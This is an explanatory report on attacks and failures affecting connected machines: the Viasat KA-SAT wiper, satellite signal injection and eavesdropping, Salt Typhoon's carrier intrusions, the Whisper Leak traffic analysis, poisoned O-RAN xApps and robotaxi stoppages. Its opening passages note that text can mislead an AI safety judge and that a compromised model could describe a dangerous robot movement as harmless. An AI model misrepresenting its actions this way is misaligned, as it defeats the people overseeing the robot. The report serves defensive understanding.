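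Even with the best figure for correct alarms, false alarms would be a nuisance at home, where almost every plan is harmless. If the test had contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, GPT-OSS-120B, reading whole plans, would have wrongly stopped about 3 in 100 harmless ones. At that rate, a robot that made 30 plans a day would stop for no reason about once a day. Today's models are much stronger than the ones tested and may do better. But a judge that reads text can be misled by it, and Altaweel and colleagues assume that theirs is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the room.

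A robot can also ask its owner to confirm risky actions, such as using a knife, turning on a stove or leaving the building. Neither university group measured how well this works. The request should come from the safety controller and name the actual movement, because a compromised model could describe a dangerous movement as harmless. Requests should also be rare, since people who get dozens a day soon stop reading them. The emergency stop needs its own connection that bypasses the model, so that it still works when the robot has stopped following spoken orders.

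## The 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite modems

In February 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, attackers broke into the KA-SAT satellite network and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. They wanted the connections to fail, whereas an intruder trying to control someone else's robot remotely needs its connection to keep working.

KA-SAT is a geostationary satellite that provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat bought it in April 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground segment. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports no evidence that the attackers interfered with the satellite itself. Taking control of a satellite usually requires a different kind of flaw, one in the software that controls it.

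### From a login in Turin to modems across Europe

The attackers got in through a management centre in Turin, using its VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in to an internal network over the internet. On the afternoon of 23 February, someone failed several times to log in, then found a credential that worked. Viasat blames a misconfiguration of the appliance. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that eighteen months after the attack, Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said the company still did not know how the attackers had gained access. They had not used a default password or a previously unknown software flaw, and Viasat had considered whether an insider was involved.

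The appliance led to the part of the network from which staff supervise the modems. Computers there trusted one another, so the attackers could move on to a server that showed how many modems were online, and then to one that delivered the modems' software. The damage became visible early the next morning:

- At 03:02 UTC, Viasat detected a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine, which made it hard for others to stay connected. Around the same time, modems began to disappear from the network.
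- At about 04:15, much larger numbers began to drop out across Europe. This went on for some 45 minutes, and the modems did not try to reconnect.

According to Colaluca in CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems, roughly a third to two-fifths. The disabled modems were all in one section of the network, meant mainly for home broadband. Airlines and government customers used the same satellite but kept their service, which Viasat managed separately.

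The flood of traffic also hindered the recovery. Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that lost their connection could not reconnect. When staff countered this, the attackers began keeping particular terminals offline. *Defending KA-SAT* (Colaluca, 2023) describes attacks on the network that continued for many weeks.

### What wiped the modems

In its first detailed account, on 30 March 2022, Viasat wrote that the attackers had used "legitimate, targeted management commands" to overwrite key data in the modems' flash memory, the storage that holds their software when the power is off. In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen of SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, doubted that ordinary commands could do so much damage. They suggested that the attackers had used the management system to send the modems a wiper,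 a program that destroys data.

Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen found a program that may have been used in the attack, which they named AcidRain. Someone in Italy had uploaded it on 15 March to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. AcidRain tries one type of storage after another, overwrites or erases whatever it finds and restarts the device. The researchers inferred from this crude method that its makers either did not know the modems well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment.

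Meanwhile, Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher in Spain, obtained two modems, one attacked and one working, and compared their memory. The attacked modem contained a distinctive pattern of overwritten data, according to Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), and AcidRain writes the same pattern. In the working modem, he found a function that let the operator's management server install and run any program without checking for the maker's signature. He said this would fit both Viasat's account and SentinelLabs' theory, but he did not claim that the attackers had used it.

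Viasat then confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had used a legitimate management command to run the wiper on its modems. Viasat's first account was therefore accurate, but it left out the malware, which other satellite operators would have wanted to know about.

Viasat wrote in 2022 that it had no evidence that anyone had used its normal update process. But according to The Record's report of Colaluca's talk, the attackers delivered the wiper from the server that sent out updates. Both accounts could be true if the attackers used the server but bypassed the normal process.

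Accounts also differ on whether the modems could be repaired. Viasat wrote that a factory reset would restore them fully, while a British government press release quotes the company as saying that tens of thousands "cannot be repaired". A wiped modem could no longer connect to receive an over-the-air update, so someone had to work on it by hand or replace it. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems. Sprint and Kia had used their own servers to protect every car, but a remote fix like that doesn't work once an attacker has destroyed the connection it depends on.

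### The case against Russia

On 10 May 2022, the European Union, Britain, the United States and other allies blamed Russia for the attack. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* calls Russia's responsibility "almost certain" and says the main target was probably the Ukrainian military. It attributes only earlier attacks, in January, to Russian military intelligence. In the American view, given by Blinken (2022) in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, Russia wanted to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The EU's declaration, which the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022) reproduces, says the attack helped the invasion. The Record reported that Viasat recognised only that governments had identified "who they believe to be responsible".

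The best public evidence that Russia was responsible is the timing of the attack. AcidRain also resembles part of VPNFilter, malware that the US government had attributed to Russia, but SentinelLabs had only medium confidence in the similarity, and most of the shared code came from a standard library that any programmer might use. The British and EU statements give no technical evidence. Agreement among governments is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share intelligence. Even so, Russia had an obvious motive, and no other suspect has emerged.

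### The Enercon turbines kept turning

That morning the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). Enercon wrote that the turbines were in "central Europe", though later accounts often put all of them in Germany. In a statement carried by Evwind, a wind-industry news site, Enercon said the turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode, but The Record incorrectly wrote that they malfunctioned.

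They could do so because a wind turbine's own computer turns it into the wind, adjusts the blades and stops it in a storm. Enercon used the satellite link for supervision and repairs. Without it, the company could not see developing faults or restart a turbine that had shut itself down, so a technician had to drive there. Suppose each turbine needed one such restart a month:

- 5,800 ÷ 30 ≈ 190 visits a day

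If the technicians could not keep up, more turbines would stand still each week, although nothing had happened to them on the first day.

Grid operators also had separate connections to the turbines and could still order them to reduce their output. For this reason, Germany's cybersecurity office expected no effect on the stability of the grid, Power Technology reported. It was also part of why the turbines could safely keep running without contact with their maker. If the grid operators had depended on the same modems, nobody could have remotely reduced the 11 gigawatts feeding into the grid.

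The attack disabled most of the modems in under an hour, but reconnecting the wind turbines took weeks. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 677 wind farms were back online by 22 March. By 19 April the figure was 1,217, and more than 95 per cent of the turbines were connected again, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Crews working around the clock restored about 19 wind farms a day between those dates.

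Enercon replaced some modems and moved other wind farms to the mobile network. Many wind farms had no backup link, so Enercon began preparing mobile equipment to provide one. Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service, because distributors sold the connections. An operator that doesn't know which customers depend on its service cannot warn them or reconnect them first.

A turbine is about the easiest machine to leave alone for eight weeks, because it stays in one place, its task does not change, and it can stop safely at any time. A farm robot could perhaps finish its field and wait. A drone has to land within the hour, possibly somewhere its owner can't reach, and a boat that stops its engine will drift. Automatic operation gives these machines time to reach a safe place, but someone then has to collect them. Few operators have the staff to collect a thousand drones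 on the same morning, even though collecting one is routine.

### A radio signal in place of a stolen login

The KA-SAT attackers had to get inside the operator's network. *Wireless Signal Injection Attacks on VSAT Satellite Modems* (Bisping, Willbold and colleagues, 2024) showed a way into a modem that avoids that network. A VSAT, or very small aperture terminal, is a dish and modem for two-way satellite service. The team aimed a transmitter on the ground at the dish, and the modem accepted the signal as if it came from the satellite.

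They tested one model, the Newtec MDM2200, which went on sale in 2012. Its software dated from 2014, but it was still the latest version their service provider gave them in March 2021. The modem did not require proof of who had sent its configuration messages or firmware updates. They made four attempts:

| What they tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Jam the signal so that the modem keeps restarting | Worked, in a test over cable |
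| Cut the modem off for good with false settings | Failed; the modem took the settings but kept working |
| Send it altered firmware | The modem received it, but the team had spoiled the file on purpose so that it would not install |
| Gain root access through a memory error | Worked |

The computer-controlled radio cost about $1,300, and the parts that raised its signal to satellite frequencies and aimed it at the dish cost about $1,000. A $350 radio would also have worked. An attacker needs a clear line of sight to the dish and detailed knowledge of the modem's protocol, but can learn the protocol and the right frequency by buying a modem on the same network. The attacker doesn't need the target modem's individual address, because the modem also accepts messages addressed to all modems.

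In the wireless tests, the transmitter was 10 metres from the dish. In a chamber that absorbs echoes, the signal got through best when it came from roughly in front of the dish or went straight into the receiver mounted there. In a concrete corridor, a signal of about 9 milliwatts got through from every angle. Bisping and colleagues conclude that an attack can work from any angle if the signal is strong enough. The corridor test only weakly supports this, because the walls probably reflected the signal into the dish, and a dish on a roof or a ship has fewer walls around it.

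For legal and ethical reasons, they did not try to overpower a real satellite. Distance would favour the attacker. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, and a geostationary satellite is at least 35,786 km away:

- (35,786,000 m ÷ 10 m)² ≈ 13 trillion

The satellite therefore needs about 13 trillion times as much power as a transmitter 10 metres away to produce an equally strong signal at the dish. The dish is thousands of times more sensitive in the satellite's direction than to the side, but the attacker still has a huge advantage. Displacing a signal the modem is already following is harder than reaching an idle modem, and remains unproven.

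Bisping and colleagues expect the attack to work on related Newtec models and, with small changes, on some modems from Viasat and Hughes. They cite estimates that equipment of this general type makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the millions of terminals in use. Their expectation is an inference from a shared technical standard, and their examples do not include the KA-SAT modems. iDirect, which now owns Newtec, did not respond to their inquiries for more than a year.

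Many satellite links are poorly protected. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) scanned 39 geostationary satellites from California with consumer equipment and found unencrypted internet traffic on half the links, including traffic from utilities' control systems. They only listened, so their results do not show how many of those terminals would act on a forged signal.

A radio attacker has to be near each victim, so this method suits attacks on a single ship or remote site. The KA-SAT attackers could reach Ukraine and Germany from the same login. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that when all of a network's traffic runs through a central hub, breaking into that hub can cause large-scale disruption.

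### From a dead modem to a hijacked machine

The KA-SAT attack is direct evidence that an attacker can disconnect thousands of autonomous machines from a satellite network at once. Starlink's outages have shown that an accident can do the same. There is only indirect evidence that an attacker could also control the machines. The KA-SAT attackers could run a program of their choice on the modems, and The Record reports that they used thousands of the modems to flood the network. But Viasat found no sign that anyone had broken into customers' own equipment, and nobody has reported a false command being sent to a turbine.

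An intruder who controls a modem can block or delay commands to the machine connected to it. The intruder can also forge commands, unless the owner's back end signs every command and the machine checks the signature. The AcidRain attackers did not have to deal with signature checks of this kind, because erasing a modem works equally well whatever is plugged into it.

According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. They entered through VPN appliances that did not require a second login step. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, much as Enercon's turbines had. Unlike the Viasat attackers, however, these attackers had access to the substations' networks, and CERT Polska concluded that they could have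 interrupted generation. The Hacker News (2026) reported that investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible.

That month, attackers did shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller heating plant that serves 50,000 people, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Staff responded quickly and customers kept their heating. The attackers got in through a private mobile network, a section of a carrier's network reserved for one organisation's devices. A configuration error let any device on it contact any other, much as Sprint's network had let a stranger's phone reach a Jeep. CERT Polska found the same configuration at many other Polish organisations. A wind farm that adds a mobile backup to its satellite link therefore needs to make sure its carrier blocks such traffic.

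## Compromised phone carriers and AI inside the phone network

A carrier's mistakes can expose the machines on its network, as they did at the Polish heating plant. Hackers can also compromise the carrier itself. Since at least 2021, hackers working for the Chinese state have been breaking into equipment that carries phone and internet traffic around the world. Security companies call the best-known group Salt Typhoon.

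### How the hackers got into the carriers

The most detailed official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from 13 countries signed. It does not use the name Salt Typhoon because the activity it describes only partly overlaps with what companies have reported under that name. The hackers concentrated on routers, the computers that forward traffic towards its destination. A carrier's largest routers handle the traffic of millions of customers.

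The hackers used flaws that were already public, one of which dated from 2018, and guessed or cracked weak passwords. The agencies had not seen the group use a previously unknown flaw. But they call the hackers' ways in "a critical information gap", so there may be other ways in that investigators have not found.

The hackers moved from one router to others by capturing administrators' logins sent over the network. They also used the trusted connections between carriers, so they could go through a company that held nothing of interest to reach one that did. To keep their access, they changed the routers' settings, built hidden connections and erased logs. CISA (2025) adds that they often altered the routers' firmware, and that carriers find many of these routers hard to monitor.

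An intruder in this position can copy traffic as it passes through the router. The hackers also took customer records, network diagrams and passwords. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the group had stolen call records, information about court-ordered wiretaps, and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The campaign affected at least nine large American carriers and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it reached more than 200 American companies and 80 countries. One of the victims was Viasat, whose satellite modems Russia is thought to have wiped in 2022.

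The agencies believe the stolen data helps Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements. They also report that the hackers changed how traffic was routed, and someone who can do that can also cut a machine off from the network. They do not report that the hackers stopped or commanded any machine.

The US government had some warning. Gallagher describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA and then withheld for four years, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden says that if CISA had published it, Congress could have set security standards in time to prevent the attacks. He may be right about standards in general, since requiring carriers to install security fixes would have closed some of the holes the hackers used. But two former officials say the hackers didn't get in through one weakness covered in the report,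 an old system called SS7 that carriers use to exchange information about calls and customers. One of them told Gallagher that the hackers did use SS7 for some early reconnaissance.

### Getting the intruders out

SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that in 2024, after months of searching, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and removed the hackers by cutting a cable to disconnect the compromised system. T-Mobile had found the intrusion early and largely avoided a wider breach.

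Removing hackers from a carrier's network is harder when they have been inside for years and have several ways back in. If the carrier closes one of them, the hackers learn that someone is looking and can hide the others. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend finding all of the hackers' access first, where possible, and removing it all at the same time. The agencies also warn that the hackers break into administrators' email to see whether anyone has noticed them.

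AT&T and Verizon said in December 2024 that they no longer saw the hackers in their networks or had contained them. In 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked both companies for documents to prove it. As of late 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that every affected carrier is free of the hackers. The companies' statements may be true, but these hackers erase logs, so finding no sign of them is only weak evidence that they have left.

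A separate problem is that Chinese state-owned carriers still have equipment in the United States. *Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), a bipartisan House report, found that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom kept a large presence there after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This does not show that the company took part, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about it.

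### What end-to-end encryption protects

A phone or a car's modem encrypts its radio signal, but the carrier removes that encryption inside its network. With end-to-end encryption, the machine and its owner's back end add a layer that only they can remove, so the carrier cannot read the data. They usually do this with TLS, which also protects most websites. TLS also attaches a code to each piece of data. Computing the code requires a secret key, and the receiver rejects any data whose code is wrong.

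An intruder inside the carrier then has these powers over a machine:

| Aim | If the traffic is encrypted end to end | If the intruder also has the owner's keys or servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the machine off | Possible | Possible |
| Delay its messages | Possible | Possible |
| Locate it | Roughly, from the masts it uses | Often exactly, from its telemetry |
| See when it communicates and how much | Possible | Possible |
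| Read its orders or camera images | Not possible | Possible |
| Change or forge an order | Not possible | Possible |

Encryption cannot stop a carrier from dropping a machine's traffic. Carriers need to be able to do this, as Sprint did to protect the Jeeps. Encryption also cannot hide which mast a machine is using, because the carrier needs to know where to send the machine's data.

Delay is easier to overlook than a complete cut. An intruder who adds 300 milliseconds to the link of a remotely driven car may make the car dangerous to drive, even if the intruder can't read the traffic. A genuine order can also do harm if it arrives late. If a drone receives permission to take off ten minutes after its operator sent it, a helicopter may have arrived in the meantime. Machines should therefore check the time on each order and reject old ones, which TLS does not do for them.

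Access to a carrier's network also makes it somewhat easier for an intruder to get the keys or servers. Many companies text login codes to their staff, and a carrier can read those texts. With a stolen password and an intercepted code, the intruder could log in to a fleet's back end and send orders that every machine accepts. Someone who controls internet routes may also be able to trick a certificate authority, one of the organisations that vouch for a server's identity, into issuing a false certificate. Thieves did this in 2022 to steal cryptocurrency from users of a South Korean exchange. Fleet owners can protect themselves by giving staff physical security keys instead of text codes, and by having machines accept only certificates from the owner's own authority.

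All of this assumes that the encryption can't be broken. Discoveries made with AI in 2026 have put that in doubt for some algorithms now in use. A more common failure is that the owner never turned the encryption on.

### Satellite links that anyone could read

In 2024 and 2025, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland used a rooftop dish to check how many satellite links were readable. They scanned 39 geostationary satellites and found unencrypted internet traffic on half the links. Their equipment was a television dish, a motor to turn it and a tuner card for a computer. They put the cost at $600, although the parts they list add up to $650 and one of the universities says $800. The hard part was the software, because manufacturers pack internet data in different and mostly undocumented ways, and the team had to work out seven of them.

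The dish picked up signals from 411 transponders, satellite relays that each serve one set of frequencies. Sixty-five carried television, and the team recovered internet traffic from 238 of the others. Only 6 per cent of those 238 consistently used IPsec, a common way to encrypt all traffic between two networks.

Nearly all the web browsing and app traffic the team saw had its own encryption, so "half the links" does not mean that half of what people send by satellite is readable. The readable traffic came mostly from organisations' internal networks, whose owners treated a satellite link like a cable inside their own building. The team could only sample what is visible from San Diego, which explains why so much of the sample was Mexican. UC San Diego's *The Sky is Full of Secrets* says the team reached about 15 per cent of geostationary satellites, but 39 out of 590 is less than 7 per cent.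 The higher figure is the share the team reached of satellites that use the Ku band, the range of frequencies it studied.

| Operator | What the team could read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Text messages and one side of calls; 2,711 phone numbers in nine hours | Encrypted, confirmed by a new scan |
| AT&T Mexico | Internet traffic and some of the network's security keys; 710 phone numbers in half an hour | AT&T blamed a satellite supplier's mistake |
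| TelMex, a Mexican phone company | 142 phone conversations in two minutes | No confirmed fix |
| Walmart in Mexico | Staff logins, emails and stock records | Encrypted, confirmed by a new scan |
| KPU, an Alaskan phone company | Data that sets up calls | Encrypted, confirmed by a new scan |
| CFE, Mexico's state electricity company | Repair orders, customers' addresses and details of substations | No confirmed fix |
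| Mexican armed forces | Locations of aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles | No confirmed fix |

UC San Diego's *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* reports the confirmed fixes, and PhoneArena reports AT&T's explanation. Other operators told the research team that they had fixed the problem or were moving to encrypted links, so the number of fixes is probably higher.

The team could intercept only what satellites sent down to remote sites, because the replies travel on a narrower beam. This exposes one side of a phone call. When the satellite link controls a machine, the exposed side is the more sensitive one, because it carries commands to the machine rather than the telemetry it sends back. An unencrypted command to a pump or a drone could be read across an area up to 10,000 km wide.

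An eavesdropper can learn what genuine orders look like and sometimes find passwords, as in Walmart's traffic. Eavesdropping alone does not let anyone forge an order, but this information would help someone who could already send a false signal to a modem, as Bisping and colleagues did from 10 metres away.

KPU's case is the most useful warning for anyone who adds a satellite link as a backup. The exposed link belonged to one of KPU's customers and came on only when the main connection failed. The customer's encrypted tunnel ended at the satellite modem by mistake, so the data left the modem unprotected. T-Mobile's traffic passed through a layer meant for encryption, but the layer was mistakenly set to use no cipher. In both cases everything worked normally, so nobody had a reason to check the encryption.

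Some operators leave links unencrypted on purpose. Suppliers may charge extra for encryption, it makes faults harder to trace, and a remote site that runs on solar panels may lack the power for it. Panasonic, which provides internet access on aircraft, told the team that encryption could reduce a link's capacity by 20 to 30 per cent. Some emergency services prefer an open link because less can fail. That is reasonable for distress calls, which aren't secret, but not for commands to a machine. An operator that must leave its commands readable can still digitally sign them, which adds little data and stops anyone from forging them.

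Low-orbit services such as Starlink were not part of the study. The researchers understand that those links are encrypted but have not checked.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its size or timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from size and timing when a person talks to a chatbot.

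A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user doesn't have to wait. TLS encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece of data, so a longer token makes a longer encrypted message. Anyone on the route, such as a carrier, a government or an intruder in a router, can record the sequence of sizes and pauses, which differs from topic to topic.

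McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of one question, whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version to 28 models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested the programs on versions left out of the training.

A perfect score is 100 per cent, and guessing scores about 50. *Whisper Leak* states that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 per cent, but its detailed results show only 13 at 98 or higher, and 17 above 97. Mistral's large model scored 100 per cent after rounding. Google's Gemini models, which sent many tokens at once, scored 82 to 84 per cent, and the lowest score was 71, for one of Amazon's models. All of these models are now old, but the method depends on how a service sends its answers, not on how capable the model is.

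A spy looking for a rare topic needs very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, the spy could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations without a single false alarm. This sounds more certain than it is. The published figures fit a test with about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the collection, and one mistake among them would change the result completely. For a spy who catches half of the conversations:

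- false alarms per 10,000 conversations: 10,000 ÷ 2,343 ≈ 4.27
- correct alarms: 0.5
- share of alarms that are correct: 0.5 ÷ 4.77 ≈ 10.5 per cent

*Whisper Leak* gives exactly that figure for four of the models. "No false alarms" therefore means none in some 2,300 tries, which is too few to predict how the method would do on a carrier's millions of conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the estimate. They also point out that a spy with more data, or with several conversations from the same person, could do better than they did.

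They told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced countermeasures by October, while some other providers declined and some never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer. *Whisper Leak* measured this and two alternatives on GPT-4o-mini, which resisted them more than most models:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
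|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

A fall of about four points can make a large difference for rare topics, because the number of false alarms rises quickly. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical for now.

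They did not test robots, but a robot that sends its questions to a remote model produces similar traffic, so a carrier might be able to tell a conversation about medicine from one about dinner. It could be simpler to tell when a robotaxi is stuck. If it sends a burst of images whenever it asks for human help, an observer can notice the burst without decrypting anything.

Robots have an easier remedy than chatbots. Services send words one by one because people like to see an answer begin, but a robot waiting for a plan gains little from getting the first word early. The service can wait until the plan is complete, pad it to a standard length and send it all at once. This would not work as well for spoken conversation, where people notice a pause.

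### Learned programs that share out the radio network

Carriers also use AI to run their own networks. Many times a second, a mast has to divide its limited radio capacity among all the devices in range. In older networks, one supplier's equipment does this with rules that engineers wrote. In an open radio access network, or O-RAN, a carrier can combine equipment from several suppliers and install add-on programs called xApps on a shared controller.

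The masts send the controller measurements such as signal strength and the number of waiting messages. An xApp responds to them in about a hundredth of a second to one second. It can move a device to another mast, reserve capacity for one group of customers or change how a mast encodes its signal. Some xApps contain models that learned these decisions by trial and error, usually in a simulator that gave them points for delivering data quickly. For example, thousands of people may upload videos after a football match while a nearby robotaxi sends a request for help. An xApp that has learned this pattern can reserve capacity for the robotaxi before the network fills up.

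Such programs are still at an early stage in most networks, but the equipment for them is spreading. AT&T said in December 2023 that it aimed to carry 70 per cent of its wireless traffic over equipment capable of open operation by late 2026. However, a carrier can buy open equipment without letting outside programs control it.

An attacker can mislead a learned program by changing its measurements. In 2024, Azuka Chiejina and three colleagues demonstrated this against an xApp that recognises interference, using a small laboratory network that sent real radio signals. When the xApp detects interference, the mast can encode its signal more robustly, which slows the connection. If the xApp misses interference, data gets lost, and if it reports interference that isn't there, the connection slows unnecessarily.

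The researchers installed a second, malicious xApp on the same controller. It made small changes to the measurements in the controller's database before the first xApp read them. They tested this attack on two versions of the first xApp, one that used images of the radio spectrum and one that used performance figures. Both became much less accurate, which made the network's service much worse.

They also tested a defence called distillation, in which a second model learns from the first model's degrees of confidence as well as its answers. It restored much of the lost accuracy in their tests, but attackers who know about a defence can often adapt to it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated an earlier form of distillation for image recognition in 2016.

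The experiment shows that a misled program can damage a real radio connection. It is weaker evidence of how likely such an attack is, because the attacker had already installed a program on the controller. A dishonest supplier of xApps could get one installed without breaking in. Hackers who control a carrier's routers, as Salt Typhoon did, have simpler ways to cut off a machine. They might still prefer to mislead an xApp, because the poor service would look like ordinary interference and engineers could spend weeks looking for a faulty antenna.

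End-to-end encryption does not help here, because the attack affects how much data gets through, not its content. The remedy is closer to the one for Shark's vacuums. The malicious xApp succeeded because it could change measurements that it only needed to read, and a carrier can revoke that permission. Carriers can also set a minimum capacity, which no xApp can reduce, for emergency calls and remotely supervised vehicles, just as a robot's safety controller enforces a speed limit that its language model cannot change.

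## Robotaxi fleets that stopped: San Francisco and Wuhan

Waymo says that when its robotaxis stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, their requests for help got through but it had too few people to answer them. Reserving mobile capacity for robotaxis would therefore probably not have helped. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, and Baidu has still not explained why. There is no sign of an attacker in either case, although an attacker could learn from both.

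### Why cars that knew the rule still asked

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and mobile networks failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all vehicles stop and take turns crossing. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

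At some of the traffic lights that failed in the blackout, Waymo's cars requested confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding, and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced this check out of caution when it had few cars on the road. A single broken light takes up little of one agent's time, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to send requests on the same evening.

Waymo (2026) gave this timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services:

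- From noon, some traffic lights were dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and answers slowed down.
- At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service. It resumed the next day in most areas.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to collect it. This is consistent with the count by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, of at least 63 collections, or 4 per cent. SFCTA's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled confuses the number of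 stops with the number of cars.

The total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights, because Waymo says it includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. It also leaves out shorter stops, although a car that blocks a junction for 90 seconds still delays people. The figure of 7,000 crossings is also a poor measure of how well the cars coped alone, because Waymo has not disclosed how many crossings needed an agent's approval.

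Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number three weeks later.

### How a small shortage becomes a long queue

An example with invented numbers shows how the requests could pile up. Suppose that 800 cars each meet 6 dark lights an hour and ask for help at 10 per cent of them, and that three agents take 30 seconds over each answer:

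- requests: 800 × 6 × 0.10 = 480 an hour
- answers: 3 × 120 = 360 an hour
- cars waiting after two hours: 2 × (480 − 360) = 240
- wait for the last of them: 240 ÷ 360 = ⅔ of an hour, or 40 minutes

Every agent is still answering in 30 seconds, and the cars are all behaving as their designers intended. With a fourth agent, the team could have handled all 480 requests.

The example overstates the queue, because a waiting car meets no more traffic lights and sends no more requests. Allowing for this, the queue would reach about 140 cars after two hours and would never grow much beyond 200, but only because a quarter of the fleet would be standing still.

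The order in which agents answer requests can also make a queue worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't use an agent's answer until the car in front moves, so agents who take requests in the order they arrive may waste some of their time. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage would on its own. He was speculating about Waymo, but had seen the problem elsewhere in the industry.

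Acting early also shortens the disruption in this example. If the company halves the number of requests after two hours, the agents can clear the backlog at 120 cars an hour, which takes another two hours. If it does so after half an hour, only 60 cars are waiting, and the agents can clear them in 30 minutes.

### What the city's hearing found

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

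The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of its emergency management department, said her staff made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of them. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor got through quickly, but only by contacting Waymo's executives himself. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, which delayed the people who could have told it which cars to move first.

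Emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. Carroll said the city had become Waymo's "default roadside assistance" and that this could delay responses to life-threatening emergencies. Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on these crews. The city can do little to make Waymo change, because the state regulates robotaxis.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppage was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. The cars' software did not appear to have failed, he said, but Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars got into difficulty. He was more worried about an earthquake, when stopped robotaxis could block roads that rescuers need.

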